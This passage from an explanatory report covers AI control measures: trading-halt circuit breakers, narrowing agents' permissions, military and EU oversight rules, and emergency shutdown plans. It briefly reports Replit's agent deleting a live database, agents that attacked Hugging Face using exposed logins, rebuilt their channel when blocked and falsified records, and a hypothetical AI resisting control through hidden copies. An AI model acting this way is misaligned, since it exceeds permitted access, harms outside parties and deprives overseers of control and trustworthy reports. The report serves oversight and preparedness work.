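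Gruetzemacher argues that breakers should fail safe, so that the system disconnects if the breaker stops working. This suits a trading program better than the controls of an aircraft in flight, where stopping may be more dangerous than continuing. Systems that may be dangerous to stop need a manual fallback that works in an emergency, and people who have kept in practice with it. The hand wheel on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did not work in the conditions of that emergency.

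### How trading halts spread trouble in August 2015

After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which a five-second pause seemed to help, American exchanges introduced price bands for individual shares, known as limit up–limit down. For a large company's shares, the band normally extends 5 per cent above and below their average price over the previous five minutes. In 2015 it was twice as wide just after the market opened. If a price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The pause gives buyers time to return, but anyone who needs to sell has to wait.

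The first serious test came on Monday 24 August 2015, according to *US Equity Market Structure*, a paper from the investment company BlackRock (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015). Share prices had been falling in the United States and abroad. According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), the most actively traded fund that follows the S&P 500 fell more than 5 per cent below Friday's closing price before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. E-Mini futures fell by 5 per cent, the most their rules allowed, so traders could no longer use them to judge how much further shares might drop.

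The trouble was worst among exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that nearly half of the shares the funds held did not start trading on the New York Stock Exchange at the open, because of safeguards against a severe sell-off. Many funds then fell so steeply that they triggered most of the day's 1,278 trading halts. Of those halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, a category that includes ETFs. At five minutes a halt, they stopped trading in each product for about 16 minutes on average.

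An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because traders profit from any gap. If the fund is cheap, they buy it and sell the shares. This becomes risky when many of the shares have no current price. Suppose half of a fund's shares are trading 5 per cent below Friday's price and the other half have not opened. A trader thinks the unopened half could be anywhere from unchanged to 15 per cent down. By that estimate, the fund has lost between 2.5 and 10 per cent of its value, so a cautious trader will offer 10 per cent less than Friday's price. If investors are desperate to sell, the fund can fall to that price and trigger its own trading halt, in which case stopping trade in the shares has led to a halt in the fund too.

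The delayed openings don't explain everything. One large fund of Nasdaq-listed shares was also extremely volatile, although all of those shares opened on time. About 80 per cent of exchange-traded products had no halts. Nobody can know what prices would have done without the halts, which may have prevented some absurd trades like those of 2010. Even so, Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* quotes the SEC's chair as saying that some products appeared to have traded well below the value of their holdings.

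InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* describes a survey in which fund providers, market makers and exchange officials broadly supported changing the price-band rules but did not agree on how. A halt can also affect other markets. The SEC (2017) released an exploratory study, by the consultancy Cornerstone Research, of how the halts had affected linked options and futures.

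In any tightly coupled system, a breaker can cause failures elsewhere if it stops one part while others still depend on it. When a breaker disconnects a power line to protect it, the electricity the line was carrying moves to other lines and may overload them. Designers can reduce this risk by having one breaker stop everything that depends on the disconnected part, but this also shuts down more working equipment.

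### Limiting what an AI agent can reach

A circuit breaker is little help when a single action does the damage, as when Replit's agent deleted a live database. It is safer not to give an agent the ability to take such an action. Stix and colleagues propose that people check an AI system's deployment context, affordances and permissions before using it.

An AI's deployment context is the job it will do and the place where it will do it. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army poses a much smaller risk than one that helps the army choose targets. Stix and colleagues regard critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research as especially risky settings. They think operators should reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

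The reviewer checks whether the job requires each affordance (a means of action, such as an internet connection) and each permission to use one, removes any it doesn't require, and makes the rest as narrow as possible. Stix and colleagues apply this to an AI that manages someone's email. The AI doesn't need the internet to reply to messages, and it doesn't need permission to delete them because it can archive them instead.

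The same method works for a database. Suppose an online shop wants an agent to answer questions about sales and correct faulty records. The database is live and contains customers' payment details, so a mistake could stop the shop from trading. A review might change the agent's access like this:

| What the shop first planned to provide | What the agent gets after the review | What can still go wrong |
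|---|---|---|
| A connection to the live database | A connection to a copy made every night | Its answers may be a day out of date |
| Permission to read everything | Permission to read sales records without names or payment details | It may reveal confidential sales figures |
| Permission to change and delete records | Permission to propose up to 100 corrections at a time, which an employee checks and applies | The employee may approve a bad batch |
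| Internet access | No internet access | An employee may send its output to the wrong person |

This agent could not delete the live database even if it ignored every instruction. One bad batch would affect at most 100 records, or 0.01 per cent of a database of one million. But if the shop needs 2,000 corrections a day, the employee has to check at least 20 batches, and may start approving them without much thought.

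Stix and colleagues acknowledge that limiting an AI's access makes it less useful, and they expect commercial and military pressure to widen that access. More capable systems might also persuade people to grant them extra access. Or they might get around the restrictions, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did by using exposed login details.

Granting only the access a job requires is an established principle of computer security. Stix and colleagues argue for applying it to loss of control, but they do not support this with a trial comparing organisations that follow their checklist with others.

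### What current rules require

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. As the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, it defines such a weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. The directive is meant to make failures less likely and less harmful, and it lists causes such as human error, faulty code, poor communications and enemy cyberattacks.

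The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest publicly established version, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. Operators also need clear information about what the weapon is doing and a way to turn its functions on and off. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though some defensive systems under human supervision are exempt.

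The limits on time and area are similar to an expiry date and a limit on reach, and they would reduce some of the danger in Scharre's example of a drone that can roam for hours. But "appropriate" judgement has no fixed measure, so two commanders could reasonably apply the standard differently. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* also says that people routinely confuse the terms for weapons with different degrees of autonomy.

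These requirements may have changed already or may change soon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year.

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act will require human oversight of civilian AI that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as some systems used in recruitment or critical infrastructure. Providers have to design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, recognise the danger of automation bias and reject or reverse the output. Overseers must also be able to halt the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

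These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

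Article 14 therefore has no track record to examine. It relies on people noticing a problem in time, which supervisors of Patriot missiles and coding agents have often failed to do. Telling supervisors about automation bias may not be enough, since developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues who knew of security incidents still approved actions without looking closely.

### Emergency plans for AI

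Gruetzemacher's plan applies after these safeguards have failed. If the loss of control is accidental, automatic circuit breakers set up beforehand would separate the systems involved. People would then investigate and restart them, at first in a restricted "safe mode". If an AI is deliberately resisting control, he instead proposes increasingly severe measures, with approval from higher authorities at each step. These would stay in force until people confirmed the threat was gone, because a hidden copy of the AI might start again if they restored everything too soon.

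| Scale of the response | Accidental loss of control | AI resisting control |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no more than one facility | Automatic kill switches, isolation and limits on the rate of decisions | Closer monitoring and isolation of the AI |
| Class 1: restrictions on important infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and separation of national networks | Cutting off networks and computing power |
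| Class 2: widespread shutdown of infrastructure | Shutdowns coordinated between countries | Switching off power and production, despite disastrous side effects |

Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of response only when the incident would do roughly as much damage as the response. Uncertainty raises that threshold. If a shutdown would cost $10 billion and officials think an alarm has a 20 per cent chance of being genuine, the incident would have to threaten more than $50 billion of avoidable damage to justify it. Waiting for better evidence could prevent a needless shutdown, but it lengthens the correction time. He thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would be so harmful.

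If a country has backup power and stores of food and medicine, a shutdown does less harm, so leaders may be more willing to order one in time. Gruetzemacher thinks these preparations are more politically achievable than slowing AI development, and they would also help in other disasters.

The plan's biggest gap is that it doesn't explain how to detect an incident and confirm what is happening. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that responders would need to tell an accident from deliberate resistance, and that he doesn't say how. The attack on Hugging Face would have been hard to classify because the agents adapted when something blocked them, even though they were trying to satisfy a test scorer rather than escape human control for its own sake. Breaking the connection between the agents might have stopped the attack, but they had already rebuilt their message board once.

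Gruetzemacher cites trading halts, automatic disconnections on power grids and emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors as precedents. These show that automatic breakers are practical, but not that they would work on national computer networks, where many more services depend on one another. The trading halts of August 2015 are a reason to be cautious even about the precedents.

Researchers at RAND have tested part of the problem by asking people to act out a crisis. Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios about advanced AI, each run lasting about two hours. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought that existing capabilities would not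 be enough, and that AI agents that had spread so widely might be almost impossible to counter. The scenario specified how far the agents had spread, so these opinions aren't evidence that a real attack could go that far.

Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that developers agree on procedures for raising the alarm and practise them regularly, and that governments consider making incident reports compulsory. A year later, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) reported the same problem in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, which covers one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds, the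 officials spent time debating whether this was a national crisis. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risk, and lost much of their leverage when an equally capable open-weight model appeared in the second round.

The Institute for Security and Technology has a scale that could provide such thresholds. It runs from level 0, where nobody has seen any sign of loss of control, to level 5, where corrective measures no longer work and the harm is widespread. The signs include deception, avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. At level 1 they appear only in research or controlled tests, while level 4 involves widespread incidents in ordinary use, hidden strategies or measurable harm. The attack on Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale because it came from a test, as at level 1, but it harmed an outside company and some agents falsified records,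 as at level 4.

Other proposals would adapt existing institutions. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examines how the US federal government could detect and prepare for AI threats, drawing on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes using China's emergency-management system, which has had a unified framework since the early 2000s.

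The exercises tested how officials make decisions, but not whether they could carry them out. Nobody shut down a network or searched for hidden copies of an AI, and there is no public evidence that anyone has tried Gruetzemacher's full plan. Developers could test its lowest level now by triggering their own breakers without warning and timing how long the agents take to stop. A national shutdown is much harder to rehearse because a realistic rehearsal would cause some of the harm the plan is meant to prevent.
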